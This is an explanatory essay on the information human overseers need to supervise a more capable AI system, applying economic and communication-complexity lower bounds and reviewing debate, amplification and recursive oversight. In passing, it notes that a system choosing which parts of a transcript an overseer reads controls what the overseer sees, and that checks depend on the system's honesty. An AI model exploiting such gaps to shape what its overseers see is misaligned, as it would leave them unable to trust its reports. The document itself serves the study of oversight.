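# How much information human overseers must receive to steer a far more capable system

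## What is being counted when an overseer is informed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence covers the ways people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an AI system. The overseer is the person or group whose goals ought to decide what happens. Oversight requires the overseer to learn something about what the system has done or proposes to do, and the system to learn something about what the overseer wants. When the system knows far more than the overseer and works much faster, neither can tell the other everything. The question is how much information must pass between them for the outcome to be the one the overseer would want. In the 1970s economists began to prove answers to a similar question about markets and other ways of allocating goods among people who each know things the others do not. Computer scientists independently developed similar techniques, as Segal (2006) recounts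 in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*.

Software development already shows the strain on overseers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. According to its prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing line by line. Anthropic did not define a contribution, so the multiple is a better measure of volume than of useful work. Volume still determines how much a reviewer must read. An engineer who needed one hour to read a day's code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours at the same pace.

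Human code review "has become a new bottleneck", according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers who rely on the reviewer's findings are reading a report about the code instead of the code itself.

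The same pressure applies beyond code. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. A person supervising even one agent would have to follow its written reasoning, the tools it selects and their inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists these streams and also describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving an agent's requests but stop paying close attention to them. These approvals still count as messages from the overseer, so the message count can be high even when very little oversight takes place.

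### Bits sent, bits returned and bits read

Claims about how much information oversight needs can refer to any of three quantities: the bits the system sends to the overseer, the bits the overseer sends back, and the bits the overseer reads from a longer record. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a city asks an AI system for flood defences and the system draws up eight plans. Naming one of them takes 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. In general, naming one of *n* options takes log₂ *n* bits, rounded up, so naming one of a million plans takes only 20. Describing the plans takes far more. If 1,000 yes-or-no facts capture the consequences of each plan, such as whether a certain street floods in a heavy storm or whether a certain school has to move, fully describing all eight takes 8,000 bits, and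 a real plan would have many more consequences. An overseer who receives only the 3 bits knows which plan the system recommends but cannot tell whether it is the right one.

In the other direction, the overseer's reply can be as short as 1 bit, an approval or a refusal. Picking one of the eight plans takes 3 bits, and ranking them all takes 16, since there are 40,320 possible orders. Explaining the values behind the ranking takes even more. An overseer who gave each of the 1,000 facts a weight on a sixteen-point scale would send 4,000 bits, and the weights could express only values in which each fact counts independently of the others. The overseer may also have to work to discover what the weights are. Segal lists the effort of evaluating one's own preferences among the reasons why full disclosure is often impractical, along with the length of the messages and the risk that somebody exploits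 what they learn.

The city can therefore reach the best plan by two routes. The system can send all 8,000 bits of description and let the overseer choose, or the overseer can send 4,000 bits of weights and let the system choose. Which route requires fewer bits depends on how complicated the consequences are compared with the overseer's wishes, and on what each side already knows. For example, a system that had learned the weights during training would need no further instruction.

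An overseer can read far fewer bits than the system sends. Suppose the system hands over a ten-million-bit transcript of its whole analysis, and the overseer reads 200 of those bits. Query complexity is the number of bits the overseer reads from the transcript and the original problem combined. Someone must also choose which bits the overseer reads. Specifying one position among ten million takes 24 bits, and if the system chooses the positions, it also controls what the overseer sees.

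### Protocols and bounds

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for who sends what message when, and which outcome follows. Segal represents it as a branching tree. At each fork, one party sends a 0 or a 1, depending on the messages so far and on its private information, which only it knows. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. The message space is the set of messages the protocol may need, and its size in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number. When messages contain continuous quantities, such as exact prices, economists instead measure size in dimensions, the number of real numbers in each message.

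Segal's introductory example has one object and two people, each of whom privately values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The object should go to whoever values it more, and to either of them if they tie. Four protocols achieve this:

| Protocol | How it runs | Most bits it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | Both people announce their valuations | 4 |
| One-sided revelation | The first announces a valuation; the second announces who gets the object | 3 |
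| English auction | Starting with the second person, they take turns to raise the price or stop | 3 |
| Bisection | The first announces "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3); the second announces who gets the object | 2 |

Any protocol that works gives an upper bound on the information needed. Bisection, for instance, shows that the task needs no more than 2 bits. Proving a lower bound means showing that every working protocol of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet, needs at least a stated amount.

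To prove that at least 2 bits are needed, suppose that some protocol led to the same exchange of messages when both people value the object at 1 as when both value it at 2. Each person's messages depend only on their own valuation and what they have heard so far, so the same exchange would also occur if one valuation were 1 and the other 2, whichever way round. The same exchange means the same winner, so in one of those two mixed cases the protocol would fail by choosing the person who values the object less. This reasoning applies to any two of the four possible ties, so each tie needs a different exchange, and four different exchanges take at least 2 bits. This matches the upper bound, so 2 bits is the problem's communication complexity, the fewest bits that parties holding different information must exchange to reach a correct answer in the worst case.

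The worst case is the situation that takes the most bits, and it can differ considerably from the average. The English auction sometimes takes 3 bits, but it ends after 1 if the second person values the object at 0. If all sixteen combinations of valuations are equally likely, it averages 2.125 bits, slightly more than bisection. If low valuations are far more common than others, its average approaches 1. A worst-case lower bound on oversight therefore shows only that at least one situation requires that much information, and most decisions may require far less. However, the average is of limited use to an overseer who cannot tell the demanding situations from the ordinary ones.

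### Finding an answer and verifying one

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 1,649 takes some searching, but multiplying 17 by 97 to confirm the answer takes a moment. A similar distinction between finding and checking applies to communication. Segal imagines an oracle who knows everything, including everyone's private information, and publicly announces an outcome with a supporting message. Each party checks the message against only its own information, then accepts or rejects it. If all accept, an outsider who knew nothing beforehand can be sure that the outcome is right.

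The verification cost is the size of the shortest announcement that makes this possible. It never exceeds the communication complexity, because the oracle could announce a protocol's whole exchange and let each party confirm its own part. A lower bound on verifying is therefore also a lower bound on finding, and the economic proofs use this fact.

The outsider does not have to trust the oracle but does have to trust the parties to accept and reject honestly, as Segal's basic model assumes they do. An AI system that recommends a plan resembles the oracle in how much it knows, but it is also one of the parties whose honesty the check depends on.

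Showing that a plan is unacceptable can also take far less information than showing that it is acceptable. Suppose the city will reject any flood plan with even one unacceptable consequence. Ten bits are enough to point the overseer to one such entry among the 1,000, and the overseer reads only that entry before rejecting the plan. An overseer working alone would have to read all 1,000 entries to establish that none is unacceptable.

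### Methods of oversight and views of their cost

Several proposed methods try to exploit the gap between finding an answer and checking it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the problem these methods address "scalable oversight". Developers need to reward the behaviour they intend even where people cannot efficiently judge it.

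In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so each debater gains by pointing out the other's errors.

Amplification splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a separate copy of an AI assistant, and assembles the replies into an answer. Developers can then train a new assistant to produce such answers directly and repeat the process with copies of that stronger assistant.

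In recursive oversight, people use systems they already supervise to help them supervise a more capable one, level by level. In recursive reward modelling, a version Jan Leike and colleagues introduced in 2018, assistants trained this way help people evaluate the next system's work.

Researchers disagree about how much information such oversight requires. One view is that the parties must exchange a minimum amount, which rises with the complexity of the decision. Economic theorems support this view by showing that, for many goals, any mechanism has to reveal supporting prices or sets of options. Another view is that the main limit is how much the overseer must tell the system. On this view, human values are so intricate that the 4,000 bits of weights in the flood example stand for something vastly longer, and no amount of reporting by the system can make up for missing information about those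 values. Supporters of debate argue that the judge needs to read very little, and in one idealized model the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. Supporters of amplification and recursive oversight expect many small judgements, each within the reach of one person or assistant, to add up to a sound judgement of something that nobody could take in whole.

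These views count different things, so they can agree more often than they seem to. A protocol may require a transcript millions of bits long, of which the overseer reads only 200 bits. The overseer then needs a reason to expect the unread part to be sound. Debate relies on an opponent with a motive to expose errors in that part, and amplification relies on other assistants that have each read a piece of it.

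## The least that any mechanism must reveal

The economic bounds grew out of a dispute over central planning. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planning board's main difficulty was a lack of knowledge. Farmers, factory managers and shoppers each know things about their own circumstances that nobody else does, and the board would have to collect all this knowledge before working out what everyone should do. Hayek thought market prices made this unnecessary. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and a manufacturer who sees this can cut back without learning which mine has closed or who else wants copper.

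Segal notes that Hayek compared prices with only one alternative, full reporting to a planner, and wrote that "nobody has yet succeeded in designing an alternative system". An alternative that nobody had thought of might still need less information than prices do, and the standard theorems about markets did not rule this out. By the first welfare theorem, people who trade at market prices reach an efficient allocation, so announcing the prices is enough to confirm that the allocation is efficient. By the second, somebody who knows everything about the economy can find prices that support any efficient allocation, but that person could also impose the allocation directly without using prices.

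Officials who cannot handle the information a goal requires may end up pursuing a different goal. *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) describes the US Renegotiation Act, which let a government board recover "excess profits" on defence contracts. The Act required the board to weigh factors such as a firm's efficiency, its technical expertise and its value to national defence. Judging these properly would have meant studying the firm's production methods, costs and products and comparing them with the alternatives. A board without enough staff would probably replace that task with one it could manage. Mount and Reiter suggest that, in an extreme case, its decisions could be random with respect to the factors in the Act.

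Leonid Hurwicz turned Hayek's argument into a mathematical question in work published in 1960. He defined a class of mechanisms wide enough to include markets, central planning and arrangements nobody had yet devised, and compared them by the messages they use. Under central planning, reports go up, orders come down, and the procedure ends, but the reports have to be very detailed. A market uses much simpler messages and may take many rounds.

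Those extra rounds can greatly reduce the amount of communication needed. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013), in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, studied a problem with as many items as people, where each person wants one item from a private list. Suppose a million people each send a planner a single 1,000-bit message, following a fixed rule, and the planner then assigns the items. By their bound, the planner will in some cases satisfy fewer than a hundredth of the people who could have been satisfied. They also designed an auction with several rounds. In each round, everyone still without an item uses about 20 bits to name one, chosen at random from those that offer them the best value at current prices. The prices of the named items then rise slightly. The number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the best assignment grows only logarithmically with the number of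 people.

### A formal model

To prove that no mechanism can use less than a certain amount of information, economists need a description that fits every mechanism. The one they use has three parts:

- a message space, *M*, containing every message the mechanism may need;
- an acceptance rule for each party, which determines the messages that party accepts, given its private information;
- an outcome function, *h*, which assigns an outcome *h*(*m*) to each message *m*.

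A state is a complete list of what every party privately knows, and the goal, *F*, specifies which outcomes are right in each state. A mechanism realizes the goal if every state has at least one message that all the parties accept, and every such message *m* gives an outcome *h*(*m*) that is right for that state.

Each party must decide which messages to accept using only its own information. Economists call this condition "privacy preservation", although it doesn't require secrecy, and even a mechanism in which everybody announces everything they know satisfies it. If *u*ᵢ is what party *i* knows and *μ*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) is the set of messages it accepts, the messages acceptable to everyone are those in all the sets *μ*₁(*u*₁), *μ*₂(*u*₂) and so on.

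In the model, the parties check an announcement, like the oracle's in the previous section. The announcement can be the record of a whole conversation, so a lower bound on *M* also applies to back-and-forth protocols of any length.

### Counting rectangles

The earlier example of one object and two people shows how the model produces a lower bound. Call the people Ana and Ben. This table shows who should receive the object in each of the sixteen states, given how much each person values it:

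| | Ben: 0 | Ben: 1 | Ben: 2 | Ben: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: 0** | either | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| **Ana: 1** | Ana | either | Ben | Ben |
| **Ana: 2** | Ana | Ana | either | Ben |
| **Ana: 3** | Ana | Ana | Ana | either |

Whether Ana accepts a message depends only on her own valuation, so she accepts it throughout certain rows. Likewise, Ben accepts it throughout certain columns. Both accept it in the cells where those rows and columns cross, which computer scientists call a rectangle even if the rows or columns are not next to each other. If a message gives the object to Ben, every cell in its rectangle must be marked "Ben" or "either".

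A conversation narrows the table down in the same way. Each thing Ana says rules out rows and each thing Ben says rules out columns, so every conversation ends with a rectangle. Full revelation divides the table into sixteen rectangles of one cell each, one-sided revelation into seven, and the English auction and bisection into four each. Since *W* bits allow at most 2^*W* different conversations, seven rectangles need at least 3 bits and four need at least 2. The auction can take 3 bits despite having only four rectangles, because its conversations differ in length.

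The smallest number of rectangles that could cover the table gives a lower bound. The four ties lie on the diagonal. A rectangle containing two of them would also contain the two mixed cells at its other corners, which need different winners, so the earlier argument about ties rules it out. Covering the diagonal therefore takes at least four rectangles, which gives the 2-bit bound again. The diagonal is an example of what computer scientists call a fooling set, a set of states in which no two can share a message.

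This argument works only if the mixed cells are possible. If Ana and Ben were certain to value the object equally, only the diagonal would remain. Either of them could then have the object in every state, and they would not need to exchange messages.

Covering the table with as few messages as possible means making each rectangle as large as possible. The largest rectangles in which Ben gets the object have one corner on the diagonal and another at the top right. Each corresponds to announcing a price *p* at which Ben can buy. Ben accepts if his valuation is at least *p*, and Ana accepts if hers is at most *p*. The largest rectangles in which Ana gets the object work the same way with the roles reversed. Any message that verifies the outcome must reveal at least as much as one of these price announcements.

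Bisection illustrates this well, because nobody in it mentions a price:

| Conversation | What it reveals | Only price that supports the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says "low"; Ben gives her the object | Ana's value is 0 or 1; Ben's is 0 | 0 |
| Ana says "low"; Ben takes the object | Ana's value is 0 or 1; Ben's is 1, 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Ana says "high"; Ben gives her the object | Ana's value is 2 or 3; Ben's is 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
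| Ana says "high"; Ben takes the object | Ana's value is 2 or 3; Ben's is 3 | 3 |

An outsider who hears any of these conversations can work out a price at which the winner would be willing to buy and the loser would be willing to go without. If valuations could be any number between 0 and 1, the diagonal would contain infinitely many states, each with its own price. No finite set of possible messages would be enough, so the message would have to include a real number.

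### Economies with divisible goods

Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter proved their bounds for economies in which *N* people exchange *L* goods that they can divide as finely as they like. Each person starts with an endowment of goods. Preferences are convex, which roughly means that a person who likes two bundles equally will like a mixture of them at least as much. The goal is Pareto efficiency, meaning that no reallocation could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

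In the competitive (or Walrasian) mechanism, a message contains a price for each good and a trade for each person. Each person accepts the message if their trade is the best they can afford at those prices, given what they have to sell. The trades must also balance, so that everything one person receives comes from somebody else.

Suppose Ana has 12 kilograms of flour and Ben has 12 litres of milk. Ana likes to hold a third of her wealth as flour and two thirds as milk, and Ben likes to split his equally between the two. The competitive message contains two numbers, the price of a litre of milk (4/3 kilograms of flour) and the amount of flour Ana gives up (8 kilograms). Those 8 kilograms buy 6 litres, so Ana ends with 4 kilograms of flour and 6 litres of milk, and Ben ends with 8 kilograms and 6 litres. The two numbers are enough for each of them to confirm that no other trade at this price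 would be better for them, and neither has to describe their preferences.

In general, only the ratios between prices matter, so *L* − 1 numbers describe the prices. Each person's purchases must cost the same as their sales, so *L* − 1 numbers also describe each trade. The last person's trade follows from everyone else's. The message therefore needs

(*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1)

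real numbers. With three people and four goods, this comes to 3 for the prices and 6 for the trades, or 9 altogether. With a hundred people and fifty goods, it is 4,900. Describing just one person's preferences in full could take infinitely many numbers, because convex preferences can take endlessly many shapes.

Hurwicz proved that if messages are lists of real numbers, no privacy-preserving mechanism that is efficient in the same range of economies as the competitive mechanism can use messages with fewer dimensions. Mount and Reiter extended the result to more abstract kinds of message because they wanted the theory to cover administrative systems too, whose forms and memoranda may look nothing like prices and quantities.

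The proof again uses a fooling set. Ana and Ben each spend a fixed share of their wealth on each good, a pattern economists call Cobb–Douglas preferences. Each person's shares add up to 1, so with endowments held constant, *L* − 1 shares describe each person and *N*(*L* − 1) describe the whole economy. The remaining step is to show that no two such economies can share a message.

Suppose two economies shared a message. The message determines the trade, so the trade is the same in both. After an efficient trade, everyone puts the same relative value on a little more milk and a little more flour, since otherwise they could gain by swapping again. Now combine Ana from one economy with Ben from the other. Both still accept the message, so the trade must be efficient for this pair too, and Ana's relative value in her economy must equal Ben's in his. The two economies therefore have the same trade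 and the same relative values, which together determine everyone's shares, so the economies are identical. In the flour and milk example, an outsider who knew that Ana and Ben had preferences of this type could recover the shares of a third and a half from the message alone.

This reasoning requires a rule against extreme allocations. Giving everything to Ana is Pareto-efficient, because any change would make her worse off, and it requires no communication. Economists exclude such cases by, for example, requiring that nobody end up worse off than with their original endowment.

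Jordan (1982) proved in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely* that, under certain technical conditions, only the competitive mechanism achieves efficiency, leaves nobody worse off than at the start and uses the fewest message dimensions. Any other mechanism that does all three is the competitive mechanism in another notation. Without the requirement that nobody be left worse off, other mechanisms can achieve efficiency with messages no larger. For instance, everyone could double the weight they place on one good and then trade competitively on the basis of these altered preferences, but some people could lose by taking part.

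Finding the efficient allocation that best satisfies a particular standard of welfare takes more information than finding any efficient allocation. Jordan also considered a mechanism that looks for the efficient allocation with the highest welfare, measured as the sum of the logarithms of everyone's utility, again without leaving anybody worse off. It needs *NL* numbers, or 12 for three people and four goods, compared with 9 for the competitive mechanism. The absolute levels of the prices now matter as well as their ratios, and people's purchases no longer have to cost the same as their sales.

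*The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the lower bound to economies that produce goods as well as exchange them. The competitive mechanism's messages are again exactly the minimum size.

### Hiding many numbers in one

A real number can have endlessly many digits, so one number can carry several others. To send 0.25 and 0.73 together, a sender can alternate their digits to make 0.2753, and the receiver can separate them again. A mechanism could pack all 4,900 numbers from the larger example into one the same way, so a bound on dimensions alone would not limit how much information it sends.

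Economists ruled out this trick by requiring continuity. Jordan's version of the basic lower bound requires that, for all the economies close to any given one, messages can be chosen that vary continuously with the economy. Alternating digits violates this because a tiny change in the economy can make the message jump. The pair 0.1999 and 0.5000 becomes 0.15909090, but raising the first number by 0.0001, to 0.2000, changes the code to 0.25000000.

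The bound depends on this condition. Mount and Reiter found that without it, the competitive mechanism's messages are no longer the smallest by their general measure of size. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of informational efficiency and showed that Mount and Reiter's result holds under only some of them, including the most intuitively appealing one.

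Continuity also rules out some sensible messages. There is nothing between "Ana gets the object" and "Ben gets the object", so the announcement has to jump when Ben's valuation overtakes Ana's. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) instead measures the distance between two messages by their meaning, comparing the sets of states in which the parties would accept each. If two numbers are packed into one by alternating their digits, 0.2999 stands for 0.29 and 0.99, while 0.3000 stands for 0.30 and 0, so two almost identical codes have very different meanings. Under this measure, the packed number has as many dimensions as the numbers inside it, and the parties can still announce who gets what.

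This approach also gives a way to convert dimensions into bits. If the parties round their messages finely enough to get within a small error ε of the best result, a message with *d* dimensions takes roughly *d* × log₂(1/ε) bits. For nine dimensions and an error of one part in a thousand, that is about 90 bits.

### Indivisible goods and supporting prices

Many decisions involve indivisible things, such as radio licences, houses or the choice of one public project over another. A single price for each item may not work for these. Suppose Ana would pay 10 for a pair of gloves and nothing for one glove, while Ben would pay 7 for one glove and no more for two. Ana should get both gloves, but each must cost at least 7 to keep Ben from buying one. The pair would then cost at least 14, which is more than Ana will pay. The seller needs prices for whole bundles, and they may have to differ between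 buyers. For example, the seller could charge Ana 9 for the pair and nothing for a single glove, and charge Ben 7 for either one glove or two.

Nisan and Segal proved that every protocol that finds the best allocation must reveal prices of this general kind, called supporting prices. They assume that the parties can compensate each other with money, so the best allocation is the one with the highest total value, or surplus. Supporting prices give each party a price for each possible allocation, such that nobody would prefer a different allocation to the chosen one and no other allocation would bring in more money in total.

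Two districts, East and West, discuss two flood plans and settle on plan A. An outsider who has heard only their conversation then tries to price plan B. From what East said, it might prefer B to A by as much as $3 million, so the outsider charges East $3 million extra for B. From what West said, it prefers A by at least $4 million, so the outsider offers West $4 million to accept B. These prices meet both conditions, because neither district would gain by switching to B and the switch would bring in $1 million less.

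This method always works if the protocol never makes mistakes. Suppose the conversation instead left open the possibility that West prefers A by as little as $2 million. The extra charges for B would then add up to plus $1 million, and the method would fail. But because each district speaks only from its own information, the same conversation could occur when East prefers B by $3 million and West prefers A by only $2 million. B would then be better by $1 million overall, and the districts would be wrong to settle on A. A protocol that always finds the best plan cannot produce such a conversation.

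The full proof follows the same steps. Each party's price for an allocation is the most that party could gain by switching to it from the chosen one, given everything the parties have said. Any valuation still possible for one party can occur with any still possible for the others, just as every row of a rectangle meets every column, so the sum of the parties' prices for an allocation is the largest total gain that switching to it could bring. An error-free protocol rules out a positive total gain, so the prices support the chosen allocation.

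Counting how many different prices the parties might have to reveal gives a lower bound. If *N* parties choose among *K* options and any valuations are possible, the bound is (*N* − 1)(*K* − 1) real numbers. For two districts and the eight flood plans of the earlier example, the bound is 7. One district can report how much more or less it values each of seven plans than the eighth, and the other can then choose. With ten districts, the bound is 63. Segal's survey gives a similar result for voters who approve or disapprove of each option. As the number of voters grows, finding the option with the most approvals takes about as many bits as collecting every ballot.

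Bundles make the number of options grow much faster. Suppose two people divide *L* different items. There are 2^*L* − 1 bundles that contain at least one item, and each might have its own value. Nisan and Segal proved that the parties must reveal a price for every such bundle. Their proof pairs each possible valuation with a "dual" valuation, chosen so that every way of dividing the items has the same total value. These ties serve the same purpose as the diagonal in the table for Ana and Ben.

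Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a desk and a lamp. Ana values the desk at 4, the lamp at 3 and both together at 10. In the matching dual valuation, Ben values the desk at 7, the lamp at 6 and both at 10. Every division is worth 10 in total: 4 + 6 if Ana gets the desk, 3 + 7 if she gets the lamp, and 10 if one person gets both. If Ana's value for the desk rises to 5, Ben's value for the lamp in the dual valuation falls to 5, and every division is still worth 10.

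If these two ties led to the same message, so would the mixed cases. When Ana values the desk at 5 and Ben values the lamp at 6, giving Ana the desk and Ben the lamp is worth 11, and the protocol must choose that division. When Ana values the desk at 4 and Ben values the lamp at 5, the same division is worth only 9, and the protocol must avoid it. One message cannot lead to both outcomes, so the protocol has to distinguish the two ties. A similar argument applies to any change in the value of any bundle.

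Three items require 7 prices, one for each possible bundle. Ten items require 1,023, and twenty require just over a million. Thirty require 1,073,741,823, which would take someone 34 years to read at one per second without a break. No protocol can avoid this burden. With two people, the simplest method matches the bound, with one person stating a value for every bundle and the other choosing the division. The bound applies when any valuations are possible and only the best division is acceptable. Relaxing either condition can reduce the burden, sometimes enormously.

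### From prices to budget sets

Prices require money or something like it, which many decisions do not involve. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) replaces prices with budget sets, which are lists of options, each offered to one party. Each message contains a proposed outcome and, for each party, a budget set that includes that outcome. A party accepts if nothing in its set is better for it than the proposal. Market prices are a special case in which the set contains everything the party can afford. Accepting a proposal from a longer list reveals more, because the party has compared it with more alternatives.

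Segal showed that a goal forces a protocol to reveal budget sets exactly when the goal satisfies "intersection monotonicity". Once a conversation has established that an outcome is right, we can list, for each party, the options that the conversation has shown to be no better for that party than that outcome. The goal satisfies intersection monotonicity if these lists alone are always enough to prove that the outcome is right. Segal calls the property this because each list is the intersection, or common part, of the lists for all the preferences the party might still have.

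Such goals require budget sets because each party would choose the outcome from its own list, which makes the lists budget sets that support it. Anyone who heard the conversation could write these lists down, even if the parties never mentioned a budget. If a goal lacks the property, some conversation could establish the right outcome without revealing budget sets that prove it.

Many familiar goals have the property, including Pareto efficiency, allocations in which nobody envies anybody else, and stable matching, in which nobody can do better by leaving their assigned partners for others who would welcome them. Some goals lack it, such as a cook's goal of not serving a guest's least favourite of three dishes. Suppose the cook asks whether soup is at least as good as one of the other two, and the guest says yes. The cook can now serve soup, but does not know which dish it beats, and so cannot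 name a second dish that the guest would be sure to reject in favour of soup.

The theorem also does not cover goals that oppose people's preferences. If the aim were to give an object to the person who values it less, a price could not prove that Ben should have it, since he would be even more willing to buy if he valued it most. The theorem also excludes a rule that makes the winner of an object pay the loser half of what the object is worth to the winner, so that both gain equally. A winner who accepts a given price would still accept it if the object became more valuable to them, although the payment should then rise. Such goals may still require a lot of communication, but proving it takes other methods.

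Budget sets can take few bits to communicate. Suppose 10 firms are hiring from 20 workers, and each firm may care about the whole group it hires. Ranking every possible group would take each firm about 20 million bits. But to verify that a matching is stable, it is enough to place each unmatched pair of a firm and a worker in the budget set of one or the other. Segal's analysis, also set out in his survey, implies that this verification takes at least 152 bits and at most about 270. Finding a stable matching takes fewer than 5,000 bits with a standard procedure of proposals and rejections, as long as a firm that wants a worker as part of a group would still want that worker if others in the group became unavailable.

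The count of bits also leaves out the work of evaluating partners in the matching example. For each of the 200 possible pairings, either the firm or the worker has to find out how good the other would be, and Segal shows that this is true in every case, not only the worst one. The parties can divide up the reading of the announcement, since each needs to see only enough to work out its own budget set. In matching, that amount grows with the number of possible partners.

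### Honest parties need the same information

These bounds all hold when everyone is honest. Nisan and Segal assume that the parties follow the protocol, and Segal assumes the same for budget sets. Even computers running fixed programs would have to reveal supporting prices, because each would hold relevant information that the others lack.

Prices and budgets, which economists usually think of as a way to motivate people, are useful even when everyone is honest. They divide the checking of a decision so that each party needs to consult only its own preferences. Giving self-interested parties a reason to cooperate is a separate problem, and it generally requires a larger message space, as Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) found in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*.

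## Carrying these lower bounds over to a human and an AI system

The economic bounds concern people who each know their own preferences, whereas an AI system knows what it can achieve and its overseer knows what is worth achieving. If the right action depends on both, neither can pick it alone, so some information has to pass between them under any oversight method. Making the system more intelligent does not remove this requirement, because communication complexity counts only the bits exchanged and already allows each side unlimited computation.

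*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the human operator cannot see from the floor. Only the operator knows how to weigh faster work against accidents. By the operator's standards, the grab is worth an average of +430 points if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is faulty.

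One bit from the robot, "sound" or "faulty", would be enough for the operator to decide correctly. Decisions with more alternatives can require many more bits.

### Finding an acceptable outcome and ruling one out

Suppose a flood scheme consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to raise a certain wall, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible schemes. The system has run the engineering models and knows which schemes are feasible, and the overseer knows which ones the city would accept. Each therefore has a private list of yes-or-no answers, one for each of the *m* schemes, and they are looking for a scheme with a "yes" on both lists.

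If the system already knows of such a scheme, it can name the scheme in 20 bits, and the overseer can accept it with 1 more. Otherwise, the system can propose feasible schemes one at a time. If the city would accept one scheme in a thousand, and acceptability is independent of feasibility, this takes about a thousand proposals on average, or 21,000 bits. Segal notes that he and Nisan constructed cases in which two parties are certain to have an option in common, but finding it takes exponentially more communication than naming it.

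Now suppose that no scheme is on both lists. Establishing this takes about *m* bits in the worst case. Computer scientists call the problem set disjointness, and a small example shows why it is so demanding. Take just three schemes, A, B and C, and consider the cases in which the overseer accepts exactly the schemes that are not feasible. There are eight such cases, one for each possible set of feasible schemes, and the right answer in all of them is "no match". Here are two of them:

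| | Feasible | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A and B | C |
| Case 2 | A | B and C |

As with the ties between Ana and Ben, no two of the eight cases can share a conversation. Suppose cases 1 and 2 did. The parties would then have the same conversation when the system had its list from case 1 and the overseer had theirs from case 2, and they would conclude that there was no match even though scheme B was feasible and acceptable. Eight different conversations take at least 3 bits.

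With *m* schemes there are 2^*m* such cases, so the parties need at least *m* bits. For the flood scheme, ruling out a match takes at least 1,048,576 bits, compared with 20 to name one. As plain text, that is about 22,000 words, or an hour and a half of reading. If the scheme involved 40 decisions instead of 20, naming a match would take 40 bits, but ruling one out would take about 170 years of nonstop reading.

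*Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) notes that even an all-knowing oracle would need a number of bits proportional to *m* to prove that the lists do not overlap, whereas it could prove that they do overlap with about log₂ *m* bits, by pointing to one shared entry.

Random spot checks don't help much with set disjointness either. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain that Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that two parties still need a number of bits proportional to *m*, even if they may be wrong a third of the time. Random checks work very well for some other questions, such as whether two long files are identical. The parties can pick a random set of positions and compare whether each file has an odd or even number of 1s there. If the files differ, each comparison has a 50% chance of revealing it, so 20 comparisons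 will miss the difference about one time in a million.

Segal proved an economic version of the bound. If two parties each approve or disapprove of *K* options, any protocol guaranteed to find an option they both approve of, if one exists, needs at least *K* − 1 bits. The proof uses cases in which each option has exactly one party's approval, so all options have the same total value, as in the ties between Ana and Ben.

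These results imply that approving an option requires much less communication than certifying that it is the best. Suppose the system recommends a scheme and the overseer accepts it. Those 21 bits establish that the scheme is acceptable, but a better one might also be feasible. To rule this out, the parties must show that none of the schemes the overseer would prefer is on the system's list, which is another disjointness problem.

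### Conditions for applying the bound to oversight

The million-bit figure carries over to a real overseer and a real system only if:

- both can refer to the same list of possible outcomes;
- the system does not already know what the overseer would accept, and the overseer does not already know what is feasible;
- almost any set of feasible outcomes can occur together with almost any set of acceptable ones;
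- the overseer needs to know that nothing better is available, and would not settle for an acceptable outcome;
- both follow the protocol honestly.

Stronger conclusions require further assumptions. Showing that the overseer must receive a million bits also requires assuming that the overseer sends relatively few. Showing that the parties must reveal supporting prices requires assuming that an outcome's total value is a sum of amounts, each known privately by one party.

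### Who has to send the bits

A lower bound on the total exchange does not by itself set a minimum on what the overseer receives. In the flood example, the overseer could send the system the entire list of acceptable schemes. The system would then use 21 bits to name a suitable scheme or report that there is none. More than a million bits would pass between them, but the overseer would read only 21. If the system sent its list instead, the overseer would have to read the million bits.

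A simpler question shows how the two directions trade off. Suppose the overseer cares about just one scheme and wants to know whether it is feasible. The overseer can send all 20 bits of the scheme's number and get a 1-bit answer. Alternatively, the overseer can send only the first few bits, and the system can answer for every scheme whose number starts that way:

| Bits the overseer sends | Bits the system sends |
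|---|---|
| 20 | 1 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 0 | 1,048,576 |

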